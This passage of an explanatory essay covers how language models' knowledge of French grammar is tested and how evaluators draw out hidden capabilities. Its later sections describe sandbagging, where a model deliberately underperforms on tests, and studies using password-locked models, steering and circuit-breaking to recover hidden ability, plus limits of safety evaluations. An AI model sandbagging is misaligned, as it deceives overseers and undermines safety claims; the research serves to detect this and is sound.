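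Dentella and colleagues expected critics to reply that the models hadn't understood the question. They answered that these models normally produce a warning when they can't carry out a request, and no warnings appeared. The lack of warnings is weak evidence of understanding, because a model can misread a question and answer it anyway. Their better answer is that if critics may reject any test that works for people as unsuitable for models, nobody could refute the claim that models have human-like language. Critics therefore need independent evidence that the question, rather than the grammar, caused the models' errors.

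### Comparing probabilities

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, offered such evidence in the same journal, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They used the probability that a model gives to a whole sentence, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(sentence) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

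Long sentences and rare words lower a sentence's probability, so a low probability doesn't show that the sentence is ungrammatical. Chomsky made a similar point in 1957 with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical although hardly anyone would say it. Hu and colleagues therefore wrote a partner for each of the 80 sentences, with nearly the same words but the opposite grammatical status. Linguists call two such sentences a minimal pair. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

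Davinci2 and davinci3 were right on all or nearly all the pairs for every point of grammar except centre embedding, on which people had also scored below chance, at 47%. The less surprising a sentence was compared with its partner, judged by the model's probabilities, the more participants had called it grammatical (correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for the two models).

Hu and colleagues also questioned some of the official answers. Dentella and colleagues had marked "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of the native speakers accepted it. Dentella and colleagues had also told the people to press one key for "correct" and another for "not correct", but had asked the models an open question. When Hu and colleagues gave four models the same instruction as the people, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in all but davinci2. By the original marking, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4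 did better than the people. Davinci2 and davinci3 still scored close to chance.

Davinci3 thus nearly failed when asked about a sentence, but nearly always chose correctly when researchers compared its probabilities. To answer the question, a model has to recognise that it is about the sentence, know what "grammatically correct" covers, and turn what it has learned about English into a yes or a no. A person can also speak a language well but be poor at judging sentences in it. Dentella and colleagues note that people without schooling in their language may find it harder to reflect on it. The extra demands of the question can mask competence in the language. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Rathkopf and Millière call it "auxiliary oversight" when researchers ignore such demands and conclude that a model lacks the underlying competence.

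However, the probability test is easier in one respect, because it compares two versions of a sentence. A learner who wouldn't notice anything wrong with *les enfants joue* on its own may still prefer *jouent* when shown both. In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected that Hu and colleagues had overestimated the models by applying different standards to them and to people. The objection is fair against the claim that models are *human-like*, since people had to judge each sentence by itself. It is weaker against the claim that the models had learned the grammar, because a model that had learned none of it would prefer the right sentence in only about half of the pairs.

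A similar dispute followed over comprehension. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023) asked seven models questions about short texts and concluded that the models did worse than people. Leivada (2025), one of the researchers, wrote that good linguistic performance may hide flaws inherent in language modelling. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) re-examines the 2023 study and argues that it overestimated the people and underestimated the models. People and weaker models made many of their mistakes on questions where a reader might reasonably infer more than the text strictly said. Answers taken from the probabilities of one older model, Llama-2-70B, were almost perfectly accurate.

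### The same comparison in 101 languages

The exchange concerned 80 English sentences and models now several generations old. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) compared the two methods on 121,305 minimal pairs in 101 languages. They tested six model families with public weights: Gemma 3 and 4, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and 3.5, and TinyAya. Each model came in a base version, which continues text, and a post-trained version, which was trained further to follow instructions and chat.

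The direct test checked which of two sentences the model gave the higher probability. The question-based test showed the model both sentences, asked which was grammatically correct, and told it to answer only "1" or "2". Both tests used pairs of sentences, so this comparison is fairer than the one in the original exchange, where one side used single sentences and the other used pairs.

Across all the languages, the largest post-trained models in each family were right on average on 78% of pairs in the direct test and 70% when asked. Llama 3's score dropped from 79% to 57%. Chen and Jumelet call this difference the "inarticulate gap". The table shows the gap in percentage points for the post-trained Gemma 3 models, with the languages grouped by how much text they have on the web. Size is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network.

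| Size of model | Most text (7 languages) | Much text (38) | Some text (20) | Little or none (36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 22.9 | 19.8 | 15.3 | 3.5 |
| 4 billion | 7.9 | 9.9 | 12.1 | 6.2 |
| 12 billion | 6.2 | 4.3 | 10.5 | 4.5 |
| 27 billion | 3.8 | 4.4 | 9.4 | 4.7 |

In languages with plenty of text, such as English and French, the gap shrinks as the models grow. In languages with almost none, such as Abkhaz and Gothic, the gap is small at every model size because the models show little knowledge even in the direct test. The largest Gemma 3 model scored only 62% in that test on these languages. Guessing gives 50%, so the model could lose no more than about 12 points by failing to put its knowledge into an answer. A model that scored 50% in both tests would have no gap and no measurable knowledge, so a small gap is a good sign only when the direct score is high.

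The gap doesn't always shrink as models get larger. In the seven languages with the most text, it was 18 points for the Qwen 3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and 43 points for the one with 8 billion. When asked, the larger model was right only 51% of the time across all languages, while its base version was right 70% of the time. The direct score did not fall, so further training probably changed how the model responded to this way of asking rather than erasing that much knowledge of grammar.

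The largest Gemma 4 model did better when asked (82%) than in the direct test (76%). Its base version had scored 86% in the direct test, and Chen and Jumelet interpret such drops as grammatical knowledge lost in post-training. But the test format may explain part of the drop. Chen and Jumelet scored base models on plain text and post-trained models on the same sentences in a chat format, where a sentence with no question or instruction may be unusual input. The 82% score suggests that the model still had much of the knowledge it seemed to have lost. Probabilities are therefore also an imperfect measure of competence, and Chen and Jumelet sensibly recommend using several methods.

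Putting a statement in the language of the test, such as *Ceci est une phrase en français* ("This is a sentence in French"), before each sentence raised the average score of the largest post-trained models from 78% to 81%. Scores rose most in languages with little text.

The pairs test only whether verbs and participles agree with their subjects. Chen and Jumelet also switched off the step-by-step reasoning that some of the models can do before answering, so their results don't measure how well those models would judge the same sentences if they reasoned first.

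### How well do models do in French?

On the 2,548 French pairs, the largest Gemma 4 base model preferred the grammatical sentence 99.5% of the time, and its post-trained version did so 95.0% of the time. The smallest Qwen 3 base model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 96.5%. By this measure, a model small enough to run on a phone makes few mistakes in French agreement.

It would be rash to conclude that that model knows French. After post-training, it still scored 94.1% on the French pairs, but when Chen and Jumelet asked it to choose, it was right only about 56% of the time across the seven languages with the most text, which include French. An examiner would be puzzled by a candidate who always wrote *ils jouent* but could hardly ever answer a question about it. She would want to test everyday conversation too before deciding, because correct agreement is only a small part of what French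 speakers can do.

A test of French also has to specify which variety it covers. *QFrBLiMP* (2025) presents minimal pairs for Quebec French, which differs from the French of France. Twelve native speakers judged each of its 1,693 pairs, according to *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026). The benchmark includes every individual judgement, which matters because native speakers sometimes disagree. If seven prefer one sentence and five the other, a model that agrees with the five hasn't clearly made a mistake.

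Human judges are slower and more expensive than language models, but according to the 2026 paper, having language models check the pairs makes the benchmark easier for language models. The checkers are the same kind of system as the models being tested, so they may reject the pairs those models would get wrong.

Another kind of benchmark is closer to the question Dentella and colleagues asked. In *QFrCoLA* (2025), the model has to classify single sentences in Quebec French as acceptable or not, so it can't pass by rating one of two sentences slightly higher than the other.

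Language exams test more than grammar, and they score models on the same scale as people. *Testing Low-Resource Language Support in LLMs Using Language Proficiency Exams* (2025) reports many models' scores on Luxembourgish exams from A1 to C2. Some results look like those of a human learner. One model answered 92% of the A1 questions and 65% of the C2 questions correctly, with intermediate scores at most of the levels in between.

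Other scores make no sense as measurements of Luxembourgish. Mistral Large, with 123 billion parameters, got 16% at A1 and 4% at C2, while a Qwen 2 model with half a billion parameters got 27% and 18%. A small Gemma 2 model answered 30% of the B1 questions and 36% of the C1 questions correctly, but none of the B2 questions. Since B2 questions are easier than C1 questions, the model probably gave its B2 answers in a form that the marking did not accept. An automatic marker gives such answers a zero, whereas a human examiner would notice that a candidate had filled in the wrong boxes.

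A long conversation on subjects the examiner chooses would be better evidence than any of these scores, as it was with the stranger. If a model passed, the only remaining dispute would be whether such performance amounts to knowing the language.

### Whether the performance amounts to knowledge

Chen, Grimm and colleagues try to make that dispute more exact in *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. They recommend specifying which system a claim is about and the target, meaning what the system is said to know. "Language models know French" could refer to a whole class of networks, one trained model, that model with a dictionary and a search engine, or the model together with the person who writes its prompts. The target could be French grammatical agreement, the meanings of French words or something else. In many apparent disagreements, people are talking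 about different systems or targets.

Real disagreements remain about what understanding consists in. On an *ability-based* account, it consists in what the system can do, so good performance over a wide enough range is understanding. On a *model-based* account, it consists in having the right internal representations or procedures, and performance is only indirect evidence of them. Chen, Grimm and colleagues illustrate this with two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP searches a table of real measurements. EQUATION calculates the distance from the formula

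*d* = ½*gt*²

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time. The formula ignores air resistance, so on one test EQUATION gets 76% right and LOOK-UP 83%. Someone who identifies understanding with the test score will say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Someone who cares about the internal procedure will prefer EQUATION, because it contains the relation between time and distance.

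Further testing can bring the two accounts into agreement about this case. If a tester asks about a time that isn't in the table, EQUATION gives a good answer and LOOK-UP gives none, so EQUATION also has the greater ability.

Chen and colleagues also describe two requirements that some philosophers add to either account. The first is that the system must have acquired its abilities through the right kind of contact with what it understands. The second is that it must have had the relevant experience. A mother relies on this requirement when she tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't yet know what love is. The review reasonably doesn't choose among these accounts, which leaves open that a model could know French in one sense and not in another. A developer who announces that a model "understands French" should therefore say which sense they mean.

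Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, are more willing to draw conclusions. They reject as a "redescription fallacy" the argument that language models only predict the next token and therefore can't do anything more sophisticated. Early training rewards predicting tokens, but that doesn't fully describe what the trained network does, just as "it leaves more descendants" doesn't fully describe how an eye works. They also deny that language models are like Block's machine with its stored conversations. The models memorise some passages word for word, but they also produce new text and have limited room for memorising.

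For grammar, the philosophers can point to evidence from inside the models. To complete "The keys to the cabinet …", a model has to connect the verb to "keys" and not to the nearer noun "cabinet". Millière and Buckner describe how to test whether it really keeps track of the number of the subject:

1. Researchers train a simple program, called a probe, to read from the network's internal activity whether the subject is singular or plural. If it succeeds, the information is there.
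2. They remove that information, leave the rest of the activity alone, and see whether the model starts to choose wrong verbs. If it does, the model was using the information.
3. When the model makes a mistake of its own, they check whether the probe reads the wrong number. If correcting the number also corrects the verb, the model probably went wrong because it had misrepresented the subject.

Researchers have found that removing information about grammatical number makes a model worse at subject-verb agreement. Others trained models only on text in which the subject and verb are next to each other, and the models still got agreement right when many words separated the two. Millière and Buckner conclude that language models can become sensitive to sentence structure and don't just match neighbouring words. This kind of evidence should persuade someone who thinks the cause of the behaviour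 matters, at least about agreement.

Sceptics reply that models may succeed only on material similar to their training data. Researchers have tested this by training transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on small artificial languages and then giving them new combinations. The networks were almost perfect at putting familiar words into familiar structures, but failed almost completely when the structure was new, such as a longer chain of phrases than any in the training data. Researchers later attributed part of this failure to accidental patterns in the test materials, and performance improved a great deal when they removed those patterns. Experiments like these can show where a model's grammatical ability fails, whatever one's theory of understanding.

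Other sceptics argue that even flawless French would not show that a model knows the language. In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, because nothing in its training connects the words to the world. Similarly, a person who knew no French and had only a French dictionary would find each word defined by other unknown words. In 2024, the philosopher Lisa Titus argued that statistical patterns, not meanings, best explain what language models produce.

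Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen answered with Kripke's theory of names. You can refer to Napoleon even if you know almost nothing about him, or believe false things about him, because you got the name from people who got it from others, in a chain that goes back to him. A model's words come from human writers, so they might refer to Napoleon in the same way. On Kripke's original account, however, each speaker must intend to use the name as the previous one did, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. Some philosophers respond that a design which reliably carries on past usage can take the place of this intention, and others drop the requirement.

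Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued that the meaning of a term like "justice" or "perpetual motion machine" comes mainly from its relations to other concepts, which a model can learn from text. But Millière and Buckner point out that this theory owes much to Block, whose version also required links to sensory input and action. A system limited to text doesn't straightforwardly have those links.

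The argument from missing contact with the world is strongest against a model trained only on text. It is weaker against systems that also work with pictures, such as the ones that counted coffee mugs in Google's test, since they can connect *tasse* with cups as well as with other words. It also has limited force against the claim that a model knows French *grammar*, because whether *jouent* agrees with *les enfants* is a fact about the language, not about any children. If the sceptics are right, a model could have mastered the grammar and still not mean anything by a French sentence, like Dummett's magical Spanish speaker. But she couldn't translate her own remarks, so a model that translates its own correctly differs from her in that respect.

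## Drawing out what an AI system can do

The Qwen 3 models preferred the right French verb but couldn't say which sentence was correct, so they would have failed a French test that relied on questions. To avoid false negatives like this, a tester has to find conditions in which the model performs at its best. Evaluators call this elicitation. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, lists common methods in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. A tester can write prompts that encourage planning, give the model tools such as a command line, pick the best of several answers, or run the model inside a program that makes it revise its work. AISI cites research in which such methods improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times more computing power would.

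Each method also changes what a tester can conclude from a success.

### Instructions and worked examples

Better instructions don't change the model, so a tester can credit the unmodified model with what it does when given them. For example, Chen and Jumelet got a small improvement by naming the language before each sentence, and the tester can credit the model with that improvement.

The gain can be much larger when the original prompt never asked for the behaviour. Shigemura (2026), in *Learned but Not Expressed*, collected 300 stories and pieces of advice from three models and found none in which a miracle or an unexplained coincidence solved the problem. When asked outright for examples of such solutions, the models gave them in 75 of 90 trials. The study is small, one person judged all the answers, and listing miracles is a different task from using one in a story. Still, a tester who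 read only the 300 texts would have been wrong to conclude that the models couldn't come up with such solutions.

Worked examples in the prompt show a model what kind of answer the tester wants, but they may also supply the ability she is testing for. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with French vocabulary. A tester may fairly tell a model to translate words as a professional translator would. But if she pastes a French-English dictionary into the prompt, she is mostly testing whether the model can look words up.

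Examples also don't reliably help models with unfamiliar tasks. In *MatheMagic* (2025), researchers changed the rules of arithmetic and gave models solved problems from which to work out the new rules. The models sometimes learned from the examples but often failed.

### Tools

*Proof of Time* (2026) tests how well models judge scientific ideas. When models could search a fixed collection of documents, all from before the events in the questions, their accuracy on one group of questions rose from almost zero to about two thirds, though the benefit varied greatly between groups.

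The tester can then say that the model with this search tool can answer such questions, which is a claim about a different system from the model alone. A translator who relies on a dictionary may translate contracts very well but be unable to interpret in court. It is also hard to tell how much the model contributed to the result. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, evaluators ran models inside software that helped the models keep track of long tasks, and acknowledged that they couldn't precisely separate the model's contribution from the software's.

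### More computing time

Most evaluations stop a model after a fixed number of tokens, so it may fail because it ran out of tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, much higher limits than usual. When a run grew too long for a model to process at once, the model summarised the earlier steps and carried on. The table shows how much the average score rose from the usual limit to the higher one.

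| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

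The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points means the models solved about 1.4 more of them on average. The small gain on SWE-Bench Pro doesn't show that the models had reached the limit of their programming ability, because extra tokens may not help with that benchmark's many broken tasks.

The size of the gain also depends on the tester's starting token limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro when the limit rises from 1 million tokens to 10 million. A tester who already allows 7 million would see almost none of that gain.

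Leading models did much better on AISI's cybersecurity tasks when they were allowed to use more tokens. AISI measures a model by the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. For leading models, it estimated this length at about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. These long runs cost about $10 each on average, according to AISI, so many users could afford them.

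A claim about what a model can do should therefore state the budget. AISI, for example, says that in its own set-up, with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble the ones AISI tested.

### More attempts

McFadyen and colleagues also let each model submit up to 999 answers in one run. Between the first submission and the last, average success rose by 6 points on FrontierMath, by 17 on Humanity's Last Exam, and by amounts in between on the other benchmarks.

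However, they counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then moved away from it. Success by this measure shows that a model can produce a right answer that someone else could pick out. That is useful to a programmer who can check answers automatically, but not to a patient who can't tell good advice from bad.

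Feedback also changes what a score shows about a model's ability. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added about 9 points without feedback and 25 when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right. Anyone told that their first answer to a yes-or-no question was wrong can get it right on the second try. McFadyen and colleagues sensibly left out the exam's multiple-choice questions, but some of the gain may still come from eliminating wrong answers.

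*The Capability Frontier* (2026), a comparison of 21 models on 16 benchmarks, warns that a single attempt understates what models can achieve, and that simply taking the best of many attempts overstates it, because some of the best results are luck.

### Further training

A tester can also train the model on examples of the task, which changes its parameters, the numbers inside it. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, out of the billions in a typical model, produced up to half the improvement gained by training all of them.

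Taylor, Black and colleagues at AISI trained an ordinary model on a single correct solution to a hard science question (*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). Its score on a test of such questions rose by 10 percentage points. They repeated the training on that one solution many times and kept the version that scored best on the test, so luck may account for some of the gain.

A pass after training shows that the trained model has the ability. Whether the original model had it is much harder to decide.

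### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Suppose two people get the same poor score on a French test on Monday. One lived in Lyon as a child but hasn't spoken French for thirty years. He spends Tuesday with French friends and passes easily on Wednesday. The other is a beginner. She takes a course and passes a year later. Most people would say he knew French on Monday, though it was rusty, and that she didn't.

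The obvious difference is how little practice he needed. One day of conversation contains only a small part of French, so most of what he used on Wednesday must already have been in his memory.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this reasoning into a measurement. They record how well a model predicts each training answer just before learning from it. If the model gives the right answer a probability *p*, that answer costs −log₂ *p* bits. An answer the model was certain of costs nothing, and an answer with a probability of one quarter costs two bits. Donoway and colleagues add up the costs of all *n* training answers, then subtract what *n* new answers would cost the model after training:

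excess description length = total cost of the training answers − *n* × average cost of a new answer after training

The result is the amount of information that the model took from its training and can use on new examples.

Suppose the training consists of French questions with four options each. The rusty speaker guesses on the first three, at two bits each, and then remembers enough to be sure of the rest, so he has absorbed about 6 bits. The beginner's uncertainty falls steadily from two bits to zero over 1,000 questions, so she has absorbed about 1,000 bits. If the official answers were random, a student could memorise them all and still be guessing on new questions, so her total would be about zero.

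One example can be enough to reveal an ability if the only obstacle was that the prompt didn't make clear what the tester wanted. Donoway and colleagues point out that "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". A single solved example shows which kind of answer is wanted, and that is all the help needed by a model that can already add.

Experiments support the measure. *Bits That Count*, a companion paper, reports that revealing an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a similar level. Donoway and colleagues also taught some models a skill such as multiplication in one form before training them on it in another, and say that this cut the information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is good evidence because the researchers knew beforehand which models had the skill.

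Even quick learning doesn't prove that a system already had an ability, because some abilities are so simple that a beginner can pick them up at once. When Taylor and colleagues trained models on one winning game of tic-tac-toe, most then won nearly every game. Their opponent always played the same way, so the models could win by repeating the moves they had seen. The tester has to compare the amount of training with how much there is to learn. Producing French after a few bits of training is much stronger evidence of an existing ability than producing one sequence of moves.

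A learner may also be quick because she already knows something related. A Spanish speaker will learn French faster than a Japanese speaker, but that doesn't mean she already knew French. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (2026), researchers first trained models on one task involving a tower of blocks, then taught them to judge whether a tower was stable. These models beat random guessing after 5 training steps, while the original model took 25 steps just to match it. The original model struggled partly because it had to learn the required answer format, but it still did worse after learning it. The earlier training had taught the other models something useful for judging stability, though not necessarily how to judge it.

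### Whether the gain spreads

Improvement on things the training left out may also be a sign that the ability already existed. If the rusty speaker spends Tuesday talking only about cooking in French, he will probably get better at discussing football too. A beginner who studies a chapter on cooking will still be unable to follow a football match in French.

*MatheMagic* tried this with its altered arithmetic. Training a model on one changed rule made it worse at all the others. Training it on every rule except one generally didn't improve its performance on the missing rule, with one clear exception. The paper concluded that the model had memorised superficial patterns, so the training was rather poor teaching and didn't draw out an existing ability.

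But the effects of good teaching also spread beyond what was taught. A student who learns how *ne … pas* works can negate sentences she has never heard. Spread is better evidence of earlier knowledge when it involves facts that nobody could work out from the lessons. If the rusty speaker uses *hors-jeu*, the French for "offside", after a day without any mention of football, he must have known the word already.

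*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) comes close to this test. Researchers trained a model on facts about some terms in the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary in biology, and tested it on 379 terms they had left out. During training, the model's answers for 22 of these (5.8%) changed from wrong to right. Such changes were much more common for terms the model had shown faint signs of knowing beforehand, so training seems to have strengthened partial knowledge it already had.

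Half-known facts also suggest that the line between revealing knowledge and teaching it isn't always sharp. A man who recognises *hors-jeu* but can't produce it knows the word to some extent, and a reminder both uses that knowledge and adds to it. The tester can report the scores before and after training, and how much training she gave, without deciding whether the training revealed or taught.

Whether training reveals an ability or teaches it matters more for some purposes than for others. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, distinguishes two. A tester may want to know what a person could get a model to do by prompting or modifying it. In that case, an ability the person could easily teach the model matters as much as one they could reveal. Or the tester may want to know what the model could do in ordinary use if some input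 brought out an ability it hadn't shown in tests. She should then be careful not to count abilities that exist only because of her own training.

### Abilities that researchers have hidden

A model may also fail a test because it is deliberately underperforming, much as a witness might hide that he speaks French. Researchers call this sandbagging. With an ordinary model, testers can't easily measure how well their methods overcome sandbagging, because they don't know how well the model would perform without it. Researchers have therefore deliberately hidden abilities in models, so that they know what a perfect method would recover.

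Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to do their best only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The difference between the scores with and without the password measures the hidden ability. They then trained these "password-locked" models on correct solutions, without the password, and measured how much of the difference disappeared.

On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, one correct solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred correct answers, perhaps because a single letter carries so little information. Training on one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, and usually did so even when the researchers had locked each area with a different password. So both signs of an existing ability appeared in a case where the researchers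 knew the ability was there.

Taylor and colleagues got more complicated results with larger models. They used two models with hidden abilities, called Cedar and Oak, and three ordinary ones for comparison. One correct solution to a task restored everything that either model was hiding on that task. But after training, Oak's score on a set of computer security problems rose by about 35 percentage points, although the password raised it by only 13. The training had evidently done more than restore the hidden ability, so the size of a gain doesn't show how much a model was hiding.

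Whether training on one task improved a model's score on another was also an unreliable guide to whether the model was hiding an ability. Cedar was hiding its ability on many tasks, and training it on a science question raised its score on the security problems by 17 points. Oak was hiding its ability only on the security problems, and training it on other tasks hardly improved its score on them.

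### Changing a model's internal activity

Testers can also change a model's internal activity while it answers, a method known as activation steering. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Felix Hofstätter and colleagues compared steering with prompting and further training on models with hidden abilities. As Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) summarise the results in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, prompting and training could recover hidden answers to multiple-choice questions, only training worked for writing code, and steering failed at both.

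Le and colleagues revisited the verdict on steering in August 2026. A network represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers. They compared these lists when a model was answering honestly and when it was underperforming, and found a direction, *v*, along which they differed. Earlier steering methods added a fixed amount in such a direction. Le and colleagues instead set the model's position along *v* to its honest value, *t*:

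new list = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v* + *tv*

Here *h* is the original list, and *h* · *v* is its position along *v*. The formula replaces that position with the honest one.

One small model's position was about −28 when locked and 68 when unlocked. Its accuracy stayed low until the researchers had moved the model to about 31, then rose sharply. A smaller push in the right direction, or setting the position to zero, could therefore fail completely. The table shows how much of the hidden performance each method recovered on school science questions in four of the eleven models. Figures above 100% mean that the model did slightly better than it had with the password.

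| Model | Set to honest value | Further training | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98% | 102% | 34% |
| Llama-3-8B | 96% | 92% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 94% | 100% | 6% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 100% | 101% |

Setting the honest value recovered between 94% and 101% in all eleven models. It recovered 99%, 94% and 44% in three models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. For writing code, it recovered at least 92% in three models built for programming, but 39% in a general one. Steering can therefore work, at least on password-locked models, if the tester sets the right value.

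The tester has to know that value, though. Le and colleagues obtained it by watching the models answer honestly with the password, which a tester of an ordinary model can't do. Their version that didn't rely on the password recovered only about 28%. A direction they found in models told to underperform recovered almost nothing in models trained to underperform.

Every method Le and colleagues tried failed on models with a harder kind of lock. Hofstätter and colleagues had given some models extra training, called circuit-breaking, that disrupts their internal activity when the password is missing. On Le and colleagues' own version of these models, further training recovered at most 19% of the hidden performance, and setting the honest value made the score slightly worse. The models still did almost as well as before when given the password, so a tester who used the best available methods without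 it would have wrongly concluded that the models lacked the ability.

In November, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) took a different approach in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*. They studied attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information between positions in a text, in four models they had told to give wrong answers. Switching off the heads whose connections had weakened most recovered part of the lost accuracy, and lowered accuracy under honest instructions by at most 1.25 percentage points. This method also depends on comparing the model with an honest version of itself.

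### Are these models like natural cases?

A password is a very simple switch, and the researchers who use such models doubt that natural failures work the same way. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained their models to do especially well with the password, which may have made the hidden ability unusually easy to bring out. In a check with very small networks, those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as those locked afterwards.

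In a somewhat more natural test, Le and colleagues rewarded models for answering wrongly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation. The wording of the prompts varied, and there was no password. Setting the honest value still recovered 95% to 101% on multiple-choice questions. But when they trained models in a similar way on free-form answers, the method failed in three out of four cases. It is unknown whether it would work on a model that had started to underperform without such training.

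Further training can also fail to reveal an ability even when the model isn't sandbagging. Redwood Research points out that a model may do worse when it imitates people than when it works in its own way. On one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did, so training them to copy the experts could have worsened their performance.

If an ability goes beyond what people can demonstrate, the tester has no correct solutions to train the model on. She can instead reward the model when it happens to produce a correct answer. Greenblatt and colleagues recovered most of the hidden programming ability this way, but were much less successful in mathematics, where the locked model produced too few correct answers to reward.

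## What it takes to say that an AI system cannot do something

An employer hiring a court interpreter needs to know that the interpreter's French is good enough. Two detectives who want to discuss an informant in French in front of a witness need to know that the witness's French is too poor to follow them, and it would be rash to rely on a French test that he failed last week. Developers are in the detectives' position when they claim that a model is safe to release because it can't help anyone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon.

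### Why a test score is a lower bound

A model that genuinely completes a task in a test can do at least that much, so the test puts a lower bound on its ability. A claim of safety requires an upper bound, a level of ability that the model won't exceed whoever uses it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can't establish one.

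The main example is CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark on finding and exploiting flaws in software. In the original tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the flaws of one common type. Researchers on a project called Naptime then ran the same model with better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on its first attempt and 100% when given several. The original 5% result therefore understated what the model could do by a factor of twenty.

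Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, turn the idea of a lower bound into a formula. They place dangerous abilities on a single scale and estimate a model's level by the most dangerous thing it does in any test. They assume that a model never passes a test above its true level, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance that they miss a model that has crossed a danger threshold is

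chance of a miss = e^(−*rd*)

where *d* is how far past the threshold the model is and *r* is the sensitivity of the tests.

With a sensitivity of 1, testers would miss a model one unit past the threshold 37% of the time, but a model three units past it only 5% of the time. If the tests found nothing, that would be good evidence that the model was not three units past. But if the sensitivity were 0.2, testers would miss a model three units past the threshold 55% of the time. So a test that finds nothing can support an upper bound, provided the testers know how likely they were to catch the ability. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that this likelihood is usually hard to measure, and the GPT-4 Turbo case shows how badly testers can misjudge it.

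### The argument a developer has to make

To get from a failed test to a claim of safety, a developer needs four premises:

1. Nobody could use the model to cause the harm unless it could do the tested task.
2. The model tried the task and failed.
3. The testers got as much out of the model as any user could.
4. Nothing that matters will change after release.

The detectives' reasoning could go wrong at any of these points. The witness might recognise the informant's name without understanding any French. He might have failed last week's test on purpose, or might understand a speaker with a more familiar accent. He might record the conversation and have a friend translate it that evening.

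Anthropic used the first premise when it tested its models on one kind of hacking exercise. It reasoned that a model would probably have to succeed consistently at these exercises before it could give meaningful help with real attacks, because real systems are more complicated. This is the right kind of reason, but it could be wrong, because an attacker who only needs a persuasive email to get an employee's password doesn't need a model that can pass the exercises. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart stress that a single such unforeseen route is enough to defeat the argument. Testers also have to think of every relevant harm before they can choose any tasks, and a model trained on different material from any human expert might find dangers that no expert has considered.

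The second premise fails if the model refused, gave up early or put its answer in the wrong format. It also depends on how many unsuccessful attempts count as a failure. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Even a long series of real failures can't rule out a rare success, by the same reasoning Wu and colleagues applied to rare mistakes.

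Testers can rarely be sure of the third premise because they cannot tell whether they have found the best method, especially if the model may be underperforming on purpose. The premise is easier to defend when the developer names the users it has in mind. A team of specialists may well get more out of a model than an amateur could, but may not match a government with a large budget and secret methods.

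After release, users may find better prompts, build better tools or train the model further. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model may learn during use. If it can do most parts of a dangerous task, a user might teach it the missing part within a single conversation.

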